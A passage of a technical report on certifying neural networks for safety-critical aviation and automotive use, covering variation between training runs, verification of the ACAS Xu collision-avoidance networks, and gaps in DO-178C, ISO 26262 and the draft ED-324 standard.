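The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated images. The copies of BiT did much better on average, but their accuracy varied 19 times as much when the contrast changed. Networks for detecting eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

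These tests are deliberately harsh, and a developer could exclude such images from the operational design domain. But Summers and Dinneen, and Zhuang and colleagues, measured disagreements on ordinary test images, so a narrower domain would not remove those disagreements.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, provide two ways to measure such disagreement. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that give conflicting outputs for the same inputs. Take a baseline model *h*₀ and the set *S* of all models of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. For *n* inputs:

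ambiguity = (number of inputs on which at least one model in *S* disagrees with *h*₀) / n

discrepancy = (largest number of inputs on which any single model in *S* disagrees with *h*₀) / n

Discrepancy measures how many predictions could change if a developer replaced the baseline with one other acceptable model. Ambiguity measures how many inputs have predictions that depend on which acceptable model is chosen.

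Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. They would reach 2% if they never made a mistake on the same input, but actual networks share some mistakes. In one of Summers and Dinneen's experiments, digit classifiers with 99.14% accuracy disagreed on 0.56% of images, about a third of the 1.72% maximum.

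Ambiguity can be far higher than discrepancy. Suppose a test has 1,000 inputs and each of 100 models is wrong on ten inputs that all the others get right. Every model is 99% accurate, and any two disagree on only 20 inputs, so the discrepancy is 2%. The ambiguity is 100%, because every input has a model that gets it wrong.

Marx and colleagues compared models that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. One model was only one percentage point less accurate than the best model, but the two disagreed on over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which acceptable model the developer chose. These were simple linear models, so this kind of disagreement isn't unique to neural networks. The task was much harder than most perception tasks, which left more room for models to disagree.

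Networks that pass the same requirements-based tests can still behave differently. If the requirement is to find 99% of pedestrians, a detector that misses mostly children and one that misses mostly people in dark coats can both pass. A data set specifies the correct output only for its own examples, so adding more of the same kind of data may not distinguish the two detectors.

Requirements for ordinary software also leave some choices open, but the team has to report those choices as derived requirements. In training a neural network, an arbitrary random seed can determine such choices without anyone noticing.

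### Ways to reduce the variation

Developers can reduce disagreement between networks by using an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, two ensembles of five on 4.1%, and two ensembles of 20 on 2.0%. But an ensemble of 20 takes 20 times as much computing to train and roughly 20 times as much to run, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. Taking the members from different stages of a single training run, and also averaging over flipped and cropped copies of each image, reduced disagreement to 4.6% without any extra training, though it still required more computing at inference.

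Averaging an ensemble's outputs makes the result depend less on chance, but the result can still be wrong. If the training data favour a shortcut, most members may learn it, and the ensemble will use it more consistently than a single network would. Testers can use disagreement between members to find images for which the training data didn't determine the output.

Reporting only an average score also hides how much networks vary between training runs. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 training runs. Among image classifiers, better average scores did not come with more consistent results. Training networks to forecast time series, such as electricity data, produced nearly three times as many unusually poor outliers as training image classifiers. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that developers should look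 at the spread of scores and the worst cases before choosing a type of model. Developers can find these outliers by testing and discard them, because their overall scores are poor, but networks with the same score and different mistakes are harder to tell apart.

Adding requirements addresses that problem more directly. A developer who requires 99% recall separately for children and for wheelchair users rules out networks that reach the overall figure by neglecting either group. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for a similar purpose. Each test checks a particular property that the ordinary test set can't measure, such as performance with a new camera.

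Engineers can use a stress test to reject bad networks, but the best of many seeds may still not be good enough. If the scores of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were normally distributed, the best copy would be expected to recognise only about 25% of the pixelated images, while the average copy of BiT recognised 55.5%. Changing the data or the type of network can therefore matter much more than choosing the best seed.

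Choosing among trained networks also requires more testing. To show with 95% confidence that one network misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users, testers need about 300 independent images without a miss. If they also use those images to choose among 50 networks, they need about 690. They need a similar number for every other group or condition in the requirements.

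## ACAS Xu: a network that can largely be verified

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers calculate its decisions in advance and store them in very large tables, which researchers have trained neural networks to replace. The networks have become the standard test case for proof tools because engineers can look up the right output for every table entry, which nobody can do for a pedestrian detector.

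### The tables and the networks

Once a second, the system takes seven values that describe the drone and one other aircraft, the intruder:

- the distance between them;
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading;
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's;
- the drone's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until they lose their vertical separation, τ;
- the previous advisory.

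The table gives a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means no avoiding turn is needed. The other four are weak turns of 1.5 degrees a second and strong turns of 3 degrees a second, each to the left or right.

An optimisation program calculates the costs from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The full table of costs takes up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues started from a thinned-out version with 600 million numbers, which still needed over 2 GB. They trained a single 2.4 MB network, with about 600,000 parameters, to reproduce it. An ordinary loss function preserved only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, because the costs of the best two options are often close. A loss that penalised errors more heavily when they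 could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%.

Most later research uses an early prototype that divides the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network therefore needs only the other five inputs. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 in all, and five outputs. Each network has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 together take up about 2.4 MB. Pagetti (2023) reports a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB.

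### A specification that is also an oracle

The table serves as a complete set of low-level requirements. Unlike a network's weights, each cell has a correct value, and a tester can look up the expected output. The input space is defined by a few ranges, such as a distance of 0 to 60,760 feet, so nobody has to judge whether an input "looks like" light rain.

Exhaustive testing is also practical. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) worked with five tables of almost 90 million states each. They measured an average of 514 microseconds for one run of a network on a small embedded computer. At that speed, a developer could test all 449 million states in less than three days.

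Generalisation hardly matters at the table's entries. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, trained and evaluated their networks on the whole table. This would normally be bad practice, but they wanted the networks to overfit because the aim was to copy the table as closely as possible.

But the aircraft's measurements usually fall between entries, so engineers need another rule for those cases. The table may also be a poor standard for judging improvements. Julian and colleagues found that their network chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of table states, yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters it reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision from 1.55 to 1.27 per 10,000 encounters. They suggest that the network smooths out the jumps between entries. A developer who treats the table as the specification has to count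 every difference as an error, even where it helps.

### How a proof tool works

Researchers have mostly checked ten properties instead of the whole table. One of them, quoted in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone.

A tiny network shows the main techniques for proving such a property. Let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let

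h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.

- *Intervals.* Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property.
- *Case-splitting.* If *x* is positive or zero, the second unit is off and *y* = *x*. If *x* is negative, the first unit is off and *y* = −*x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the property.
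- *Relaxation.* The tool replaces each unit with a straight line that lies on or above it. If the unit's input *z* ranges from *l* (negative) to *u* (positive), then max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Here this gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two bounds add up to exactly 1, so the tool needs no split.

Case-splitting is exact, but 300 units can require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Relaxation is fast, but in a deep network the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up. Modern tools therefore calculate bounds by relaxation and, if these are too loose, split one unit or one input range and calculate again. Many units never need a split, because their input stays on one side of zero throughout the region.

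The network is much easier to verify because it has only five inputs. Halving every input range produces 32 smaller regions, each with tighter bounds. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷² regions.

### Why verification is hard in general

Lopez (2022) notes that verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem. This means that a counterexample is quick to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof works by translating logic puzzles into networks. In 3-SAT, a standard problem of this kind, one has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

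max(0, b − a − c)

outputs 1 if the values violate this clause and 0 if they satisfy it. The network also has to reject values between 0 and 1. The expression

a − max(0, 2a − 1)

does this, because it is zero only when *a* is 0 or 1. Proving that no allowed input satisfies every clause then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. A tool that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

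Such a tool would prove that P = NP, which remains an open question. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. The 2026 competition for proof tools included 100 networks that encoded 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

### From days to seconds

The ten ACAS Xu properties make 186 problems, because four of them apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days per problem, and that some never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds per problem, so that all 186 fit into six hours.

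In 2026, three of the 13 tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved every problem within that limit. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. On the first 45 problems in the published list, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement, since these tools can use graphics processors.

Image networks are still much harder to verify. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties for traffic-sign classifiers, although α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them. The best tool solved 38 of 60 problems about classifiers of small images, which the organisers had selected to include difficult ones.

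A wrong proof would be worse than no proof, and some tools gave wrong answers. On the ACAS Xu problems, one tool received three penalties for incorrect results, another received one, and a third received 46 because a late bug had corrupted its counterexamples. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second overall, had an AI coding agent write it over two months. A regulator would need a reason to trust any of these tools. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

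The 47 counterexamples aren't necessarily faults in the networks. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the tables themselves, four failed on at least one table. Some of these failures may only mean that a property written for one network doesn't suit the other tables. But a network that copied its table perfectly would violate the same properties as the table, and engineers would then have to decide whether the table or the property was wrong.

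### Keeping part of the table

Damour and colleagues check the networks against the table instead of the ten properties, and keep the table wherever the check fails. The method has four steps:

1. Cut the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at its corners. In 87% of boxes there is only one.
3. Prove that the network can give no other advisory anywhere in the box.
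4. If the proof fails, store that part of the table. In flight, a small program checks which box the aircraft is in and uses the stored entries instead of the network.

The third step also defines correct output between entries. If the corners of a box have different advisories, the network may output any of them at any point in the box.

To keep the number of boxes manageable, the researchers assumed that the aircraft flew at the same altitude and at constant speeds of 438 and 414 feet a second. That left 304,000 boxes. A fast relaxation tool went through them in 14 to 16 minutes, depending on the network. Exact tools then took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it had left undecided.

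The failed boxes took up 974 kB for a previously published network design and about 4 kB for each of two networks that the researchers trained themselves, all tiny compared with the original 4 GB. At 24 bytes a box, the published design had roughly 40,600 failed boxes (13%) and the other two networks had about 170 each.

Covering all combinations of speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same pace, even the quickest of these analyses would take about eight months, although today's tools are faster and can work on many boxes in parallel. Damour and colleagues argue that their two speeds are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft lead to similar decisions. A developer would have to justify this claim about the table's behaviour separately.

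Their safety argument treats the table as the requirement for the network. They also question whether agreement with a standardised table is enough, and add simulations that compare the two designs in flight. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of reasoning into patterns for the aviation standard in preparation. The later design in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* rounds every measurement to a table entry, so it needs no proof about the space between entries.

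### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of these checks covers a single decision. A drone makes a new decision every second, and each turn changes the inputs to the next decision. Engineers call this a closed loop. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still steer the drone into a collision over several steps.

Bak and Tran analysed the loop under very favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They count a collision when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude, and they check once a second. Their program works backwards:

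1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed and heading.
2. Calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those positions, speeds and headings to a grid, and run the networks to see which of them would have led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier state is left, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active.

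If the program reaches such a starting point, it has found a collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

With a coarse grid of 1.27 million groups, the program usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks collided too. In one case, a fast intruder collided with a slow drone that had started turning as soon as the system became active. In a second, more worrying case, the system turned the drone back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. In a third, a value for the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees a few seconds before the collision, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. The two angles represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

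Random testing would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 tests of 1.5 million simulated encounters each. When the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, each test found 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most tests found none.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed in the system's range when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million groups. It is of little use for most drones, because these speeds are higher than an airliner's cruising speed. At 950 to 1,000 feet a second, they found another collision in the original system. For slower drones, they report a proof for only one combination of speeds, with the drone at 200 feet a second and the intruder at 185. That proof took about a minute.

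Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the tables, so their experiment does not show that the networks caused the failures. The table in Julian and colleagues' simulations also allowed some near collisions, though the simulated sensors were imperfect. A perfect copy of the table might therefore fail in some of the same encounters, and comparing the network with the table would not reveal those failures.

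Closed-loop proofs are even harder when they must cover unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) attributes this partly to the intractability of analysing networks and the equations of motion.

### Proofs about real numbers

Many proof tools calculate with exact real numbers, while the drone's computer rounds. If a proof shows that a right turn always scores better than a left turn, but by as little as 10⁻⁹, rounding could reverse the order, and the deployed network would violate the proved property.

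This already causes trouble in the competitions. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. Accepting counterexamples within a small tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the property, and one tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the changed one. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to meet the stated limits exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

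A developer can allow for rounding by proving the property with a safety margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error. PyRAT instead includes rounding error in the bounds it computes when it runs on an ordinary processor. For a system that rounds its inputs to a grid, as Bak and Tran's does, the simplest solution is to run the actual program on the actual computer for every grid point. The results then include all rounding errors, but this works only because there are so few inputs.

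### Compressing the table without a network

With a complete specification, engineers can also do without the network. Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables into binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input. When two branches continue with the same questions and answers, the diagram stores them only once. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many branches can be shared.

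Each state needs 30 bits. Asking the questions in a better order cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. Boniol and colleagues converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every table entry.

| Version | Size for each table | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | – |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | 57–70% of states that call for a turn |
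| Networks with stored table entries | at least 65 MB | Stored entries replace known errors |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | Every state |

The low agreement comes from a test of five of the 45 networks. These matched the table in 92–99% of the states that need no turn. Such states make up most of the table, so an overall average would have hidden the low agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between versions of the table, since the networks copied an early prototype.

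The diagrams were also faster on the embedded computer mentioned above. They took 7 microseconds on average, and their longest run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 16.4 milliseconds for the networks' longest run.

One serious limitation of the diagrams is that they store only the best advisory, not the five costs. ACAS Xu needs the costs to combine advice about several intruders, so the diagrams can handle only one. The system in Julian and colleagues' paper also averages the costs over several possible positions when sensor readings are uncertain, which the diagrams presumably can't do either. Networks still have an advantage because they output all five costs.

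### Which advantages carry over

ACAS Xu has only a few numerical inputs and a complete reference for the right answer. Other learned components may lack one or both of these advantages.

Proof tools can already handle more than five inputs. The networks Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition use 400 to 800 sensor values to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 properties, proving 45 and refuting 17. Most such properties concern only a small region around one recorded measurement, and they do not define the correct estimate. The helicopter weight estimator similarly has 350 input values and no table of correct answers.

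The method transfers better to networks that replace a slow but trusted algorithm, such as the Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes. The algorithm can label as many test inputs as the developer wants. If the network has few enough input variables, the developer can also divide the input space into boxes and fall back on the original algorithm in any box where the proof fails.

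These components are also the ones for which a network is hardest to justify. Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate that would require developers to program a component if a programmed version were acceptable, and for a single intruder the decision diagram may well be acceptable. A pedestrian detector easily passes this gate, but it has no table to check against, and its input space is too large to search.

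## Which DO-178C objectives fail as written

A developer who chooses DO-178C has to account for each objective separately, and a network can satisfy one easily but fail another. Several groups have looked for problems in applying the aviation standards to learned systems, but only two of them worked through individual objectives.

### Four gap analyses

The earliest study was *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), written for the FAA. NASA surveyed adaptive systems, and a team at the avionics company Honeywell then worked through the development and verification objectives of DO-178C for one example, an adaptive flight controller. For each objective, the team recorded its purpose, why the controller would have trouble meeting it, and what might help.

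The controller keeps learning in flight, which causes two problems that a frozen network doesn't have. Its parameters can take infinitely many values, so testing can't show that it meets its requirements with all of them. Testers also can't work out the right output for a test without knowing what the controller has learned so far. Other difficulties apply to frozen networks too, such as using trace links to show that there is no unintended functionality. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a counterpart of equivalence classes for what the system had learned, and a matching coverage measure, but wrote that neither technique was known. They recommended relying more on formal analysis and less on testing. The study does not represent FAA policy.

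Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, report on a project by an industry research group whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The group reviewed more than 150 papers, drafted a development process for learned systems, and examined monitors that limit what such systems can do in flight. It concluded that the first learned systems in commercial aircraft would stop learning before entering service. The paper also describes a use of machine learning that puts no learned component on the aircraft and requires no change to DO-178C. Engineers can let a learning program find the best settings for an ordinary flight controller, fix those settings, and verify the controller in the usual way.

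A joint committee of EUROCAE and the standards organisation SAE International followed with a formal list of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988 or ER-022. According to SAE International, the document was meant to establish "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". The concerns are general, such as whether the training data are sufficient and whether anyone can explain the model. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the document gives no details on specific objectives.

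Two papers, the Level D analysis and the Runway Sign Classifier, assess each objective against a specific way of developing a network, so some of their results would change if a developer gave the network a different place among the requirements.

### The objectives, sorted by result

The table below applies the four possible results to a frozen network for a perception task. It treats the trained network as low-level requirements, as Dmitriev and colleagues do. The exceptions are the two rows on parameter data items (PDIs), which apply if the developer declares the weights as data instead. "A-4#6" means objective 6 in Table A-4 of DO-178C.

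| Result | Objective | Levels | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be met | A-2#5: identify derived low-level requirements and report them for safety review | A–C | Nobody can list the design choices that training made |
| Cannot be met | A-4#6: trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | A–C | Each weight serves many functions |
| Cannot be met | A-7#4: cover the low-level requirements with tests | A–C | Nobody can list the requirements that the weights express |
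| Met, but gives almost no evidence | A-7#5, 6 and 7: MC/DC, decision and statement coverage | A; A–B; A–C | One input can execute all of the inference code |
| Met, but gives almost no evidence | A-5#9: cover every element of the PDI file in verification | A–C | Nearly every test uses nearly every weight |
| Met if reinterpreted | A-5#8: show that the PDI file is correct and complete | A–D | "Correct" has to mean "as trained" |
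| Met if reinterpreted | A-4#1: show that low-level requirements comply with high-level ones | A–C | Tests on images replace a comparison of two texts |
| Met if reinterpreted | A-6#1: show that the executable code complies with high-level requirements | A–D | The requirement has to allow some wrong outputs |
| Unchanged | A-6#3: show that the executable code complies with low-level requirements | A–C | Testers can compare the code's outputs with the trained network's |
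| Unchanged | A-4#13: confirm that partitions keep programs apart | A–D | It doesn't matter what the programs compute |
| Unchanged | A-2#7: produce the executable code and load it | A–D | The network runs as ordinary code |
| Unchanged | Tables A-1 and A-8 to A-10: planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the regulator | A–D | They concern the organisation of the work and its records |

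Dmitriev and colleagues would list A-6#1 as unchanged, because testers can still derive their tests from a written requirement. But the pass criterion is different. The landing warning has to pass all of its tests, and DO-178C requires the team to explain any discrepancy (A-7#2). *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) gives the example of a requirement to recognise an object with a probability of 98%. A network can meet that requirement while failing on two images in a hundred, and the team may never find out why it failed on those two.

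There is less disagreement about the last four rows. Even for a controller that learns in flight, Wilkinson and colleagues judged that loading the code, and possibly partitioning, would be no harder than usual. Configuration management raises only practical problems. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, can be slow with large collections of images, so Dmitriev and colleagues added an extension that stores the images separately.

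Every objective in the "cannot be met" rows concerns low-level requirements, and those objectives begin at Level C.

### Why Level D is achievable

Only 13 of the development and verification objectives apply at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues set aside partitioning, because they consider only Level D software, and the correctness of PDI files, because they reject the use of those files. They argue that a developer can meet the other 11. Two of these are met by definition, because high-level requirements must comply with and trace to the system requirements, and in this workflow a single document serves as both.

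The same reasoning applies to a network built into a programmable chip instead of running as software. The hardware standard, DO-254, doesn't require traceability of low-level requirements at Level D either.

This is a fair reading of DO-178C, but it doesn't solve the traceability problem. Level D leaves out the objectives on low-level requirements for all software, because a failure would have only minor effects. The main evidence that an ordinary Level D program is correct comes from reviewing its requirements and testing the finished code against them. A network can supply the same kind of evidence, so it is at less of a disadvantage than at higher levels, though still at some, because a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about the next.

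### The Runway Sign Classifier at Level C

Dmitriev and colleagues describe three possible uses for their sign classifier. In the first, it shows pilots the signs it has detected, which needs Level D. In the second, it warns the crew or brakes automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without the controller's approval, which needs Level C. In the third, it helps steer an aircraft that taxis by itself, which needs Level B or A. They completed the first version and then developed the second.

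They analyzed 23 objectives one by one, all of which apply at Level C but not at Level D. Three of these concern simulation and come from DO-331, the supplement on model-based development. They left out the objectives on source code, which they expect ordinary methods to meet. By their count, they met 14 of the 23 directly, covered four by testing the networks as models rather than as code on the aircraft's computer, and used the system's architecture to justify the other five.

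| Basis for the result | Objectives | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The trained networks serve as the design | A-2#4 | 1 |
| Peer review of the written requirements | A-3#4, 5, 7 | 3 |
| Tests of the networks on images | A-4#1, 2, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| Peer review of the networks against design standards | A-4#5, 12 | 2 |
| Checks of the test images, procedures and results | MB.A-4#MB14, 15, 16 | 3 |
| The same tests and checks, in place of tests of the executable code | A-6#3, 4; A-7#1, 2 | 4 |
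| Two different networks and a monitor | A-2#5; A-4#6; A-7#4, 7 | 4 |
| Ordinary analysis, which the team did not carry out | A-7#8 | 1 |

The architecture therefore supports four of the five objectives. The remaining one, A-7#8, requires tests to cover the flow of data and control between software components. The team left it to traditional methods, which should work, since those components are ordinary code.

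The four objectives covered at model level add no new evidence, because they depend on tests and reviews that already count towards the 14. Twelve of the 23 results depend on testing the networks with images or on checks of those tests. All the images came from flight simulators. One set of tests can legitimately support several objectives, but a weakness in it, such as a type of sign missing from the images, would affect all 12 results.

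### Whether redundancy can meet a coverage objective

The classifier's monitor blocks any output on which the two networks disagree. Dmitriev and colleagues use it to justify two coverage objectives, A-7#4 (low-level requirements) and A-7#7 (statements in the code).

A coverage objective is met when the tests have exercised everything they should. The monitor works in flight, after testing is over, so it doesn't make the tests more thorough. Adding a second network doesn't supply the missing night images, for example. Nor does it reveal the derived requirements needed for A-2#5 or the trace links needed for A-4#6.

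Redundancy can justify leaving these objectives out. Under ARP4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, a component's level depends partly on whether other components would also have to fail independently before harm occurred. Dmitriev and colleagues apply this rule to assign each network to Level D while the system stays at Level C. None of the four objectives applies at Level D. The argument is then that each network may have behaviour nobody has examined, but an error in one network will not reach the crew.

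This kind of argument is familiar in aviation, and it would be a good one if the networks failed independently. Luettig and colleagues doubt that developers can yet use it for learned components, noting that nobody has proved that such components stay independent or that a system can reliably identify which one is performing badly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA won't lower the level of a learned component simply because the component is part of a larger system. This doesn't expressly exclude a reduction based on two different networks, but a developer would have to argue for it.

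The monitor also protects only against false alarms and needless braking. If it blocks a doubtful output when the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign, it withholds a warning that the crew needs. The monitor marks its signal as invalid when this happens, so a display could tell the crew that the system isn't working. The team's target of more than 95% availability would still allow the system to be silent for almost one sign in twenty.

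### Whether the two networks are independent

The team made the networks different in several ways:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

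Different people developed the models. The requirements also call for different hardware, but the case study covered only the models, not their deployment on aircraft hardware.

These differences protect well against programming mistakes, because an error in the Python code is unlikely to also appear in the MATLAB version. They protect less against gaps in the data, because both sets of images follow the same written requirements. Neither network learned from real photographs, so both could misread a sign if worn paint or glare on a real lens makes it look unlike anything in either simulator.

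Dmitriev and colleagues cite the overlap between the networks' boxes as evidence that the networks differ. On the FlightGear test images, the overlap averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the curve they fitted, fewer than 2% of overlaps would fall below the monitor's limit of 0.32. But overlap measures how closely the networks agree on a sign's position, and two networks can place a sign slightly differently while both misread it.

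A direct test of independence would count the images on which both networks make the same mistake and compare that number with the number expected from their separate error rates. The paper reports no such count. If each network were wrong on 1% of signs and their errors were as strongly correlated as those Gottschalk and colleagues measured, both would be wrong on the same sign about 60 times as often as if their errors were independent. The monitor would catch these errors only if the networks gave different wrong answers or placed the sign in clearly different positions.

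### The FAA's approach and EASA's

The two main regulators, the FAA and EASA, agree that existing methods have gaps. The FAA is starting with individual applications and plans to write general guidance later, while EASA is writing the guidance first. The table summarises the comparison by Bezzecchi and colleagues.

| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Existing processes, except where they are clearly inadequate | New objectives for data, training and the trained model |
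| How an applicant gets agreement | An Issue Paper, which settles one novel question for one project | Special conditions and review items based on EASA's concept papers |
| First applications | Frozen networks in less critical functions | Networks trained offline with supervised learning, with no learned items at Level A or B |

The FAA's first agreement of this kind was with Collins Aerospace, for the network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins began with a white paper that described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved Issue Paper. The network received no relief for being only a small part of a larger program. This account is partly the applicant's own,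 since Cofer, one of its three authors, works at Collins.

The approval shows that a developer can get a neural network through the FAA's existing process. It doesn't show how to meet the objectives that fail, because the function is at Level D, where those objectives don't apply. The task also avoids most perception problems, since the original algorithm supplies the right answers, and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

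EASA's guidance gives a Level D developer less of an advantage. Luettig and colleagues applied it to a small network that identifies the type of LED lamp connected to an aircraft computer, and found that the number of objectives changes little with the assurance level. Levels A and B do not differ, and B and C differ mostly in who must work independently of whom. A developer therefore can't avoid the hardest questions by choosing a less critical function. One objective, DM-08, requires the applicant to confirm that the data suit the operational design domain, but Luettig and colleagues knew of no reliable way to decide how much data was enough, even for this simple task.

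Dmitriev and colleagues found no counterpart in EASA's guidance for derived requirements, trace links or the two coverage objectives they justified by the architecture. EASA instead asks for evidence about data, training and performance.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA has since begun moving from general guidance to requirements for particular areas of aviation.

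### The standard still in draft

Both regulators are helping to develop a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Three supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027.

The standard is already late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the committee's target date. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second for March 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried about the timing because it wants to use the standard in rules that the EU's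 AI Act requires.

ED-324 adds a stage between the guidelines for whole aircraft systems and the standards for software and hardware. In this stage, developers write requirements for the learned component, manage its data, and train and verify the model. They then implement the trained model under DO-178C or DO-254, which are unchanged. As in the Level D workflow of Dmitriev and colleagues, training happens before the software process begins. ED-324 thus moves training, the step that nobody can trace, outside DO-178C and relies instead on evidence about data and model performance.

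The 2025 draft also changes what it means for software to be correct. The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and it equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Together, these statements imply that a network that misses one sign in a hundred can count as correct if its requirements allow that many misses. A-6#1 has to be reinterpreted in this way, which makes the choice of threshold a safety decision.

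The first edition covers only networks trained offline with supervised learning, and only up to Level C, so developers cannot use it for a learned component that the safety assessment assigns to Level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels. Applications such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance may well require Level A or B, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

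## Which ISO 26262 requirements fail as written

DO-178C's objectives mostly leave the choice of method to the developer, but many requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, come with a table that lists methods and how strongly each is recommended at each ASIL. For a learned component, a carmaker has to determine whether it can use a listed method and, if not, whether anything else would satisfy the requirement.

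### Tables of methods

Salay and colleagues reproduce one such table, on handling errors in a software architecture. In it, "++" means "highly recommended", "+" means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a failed operation | + | + | + | + |
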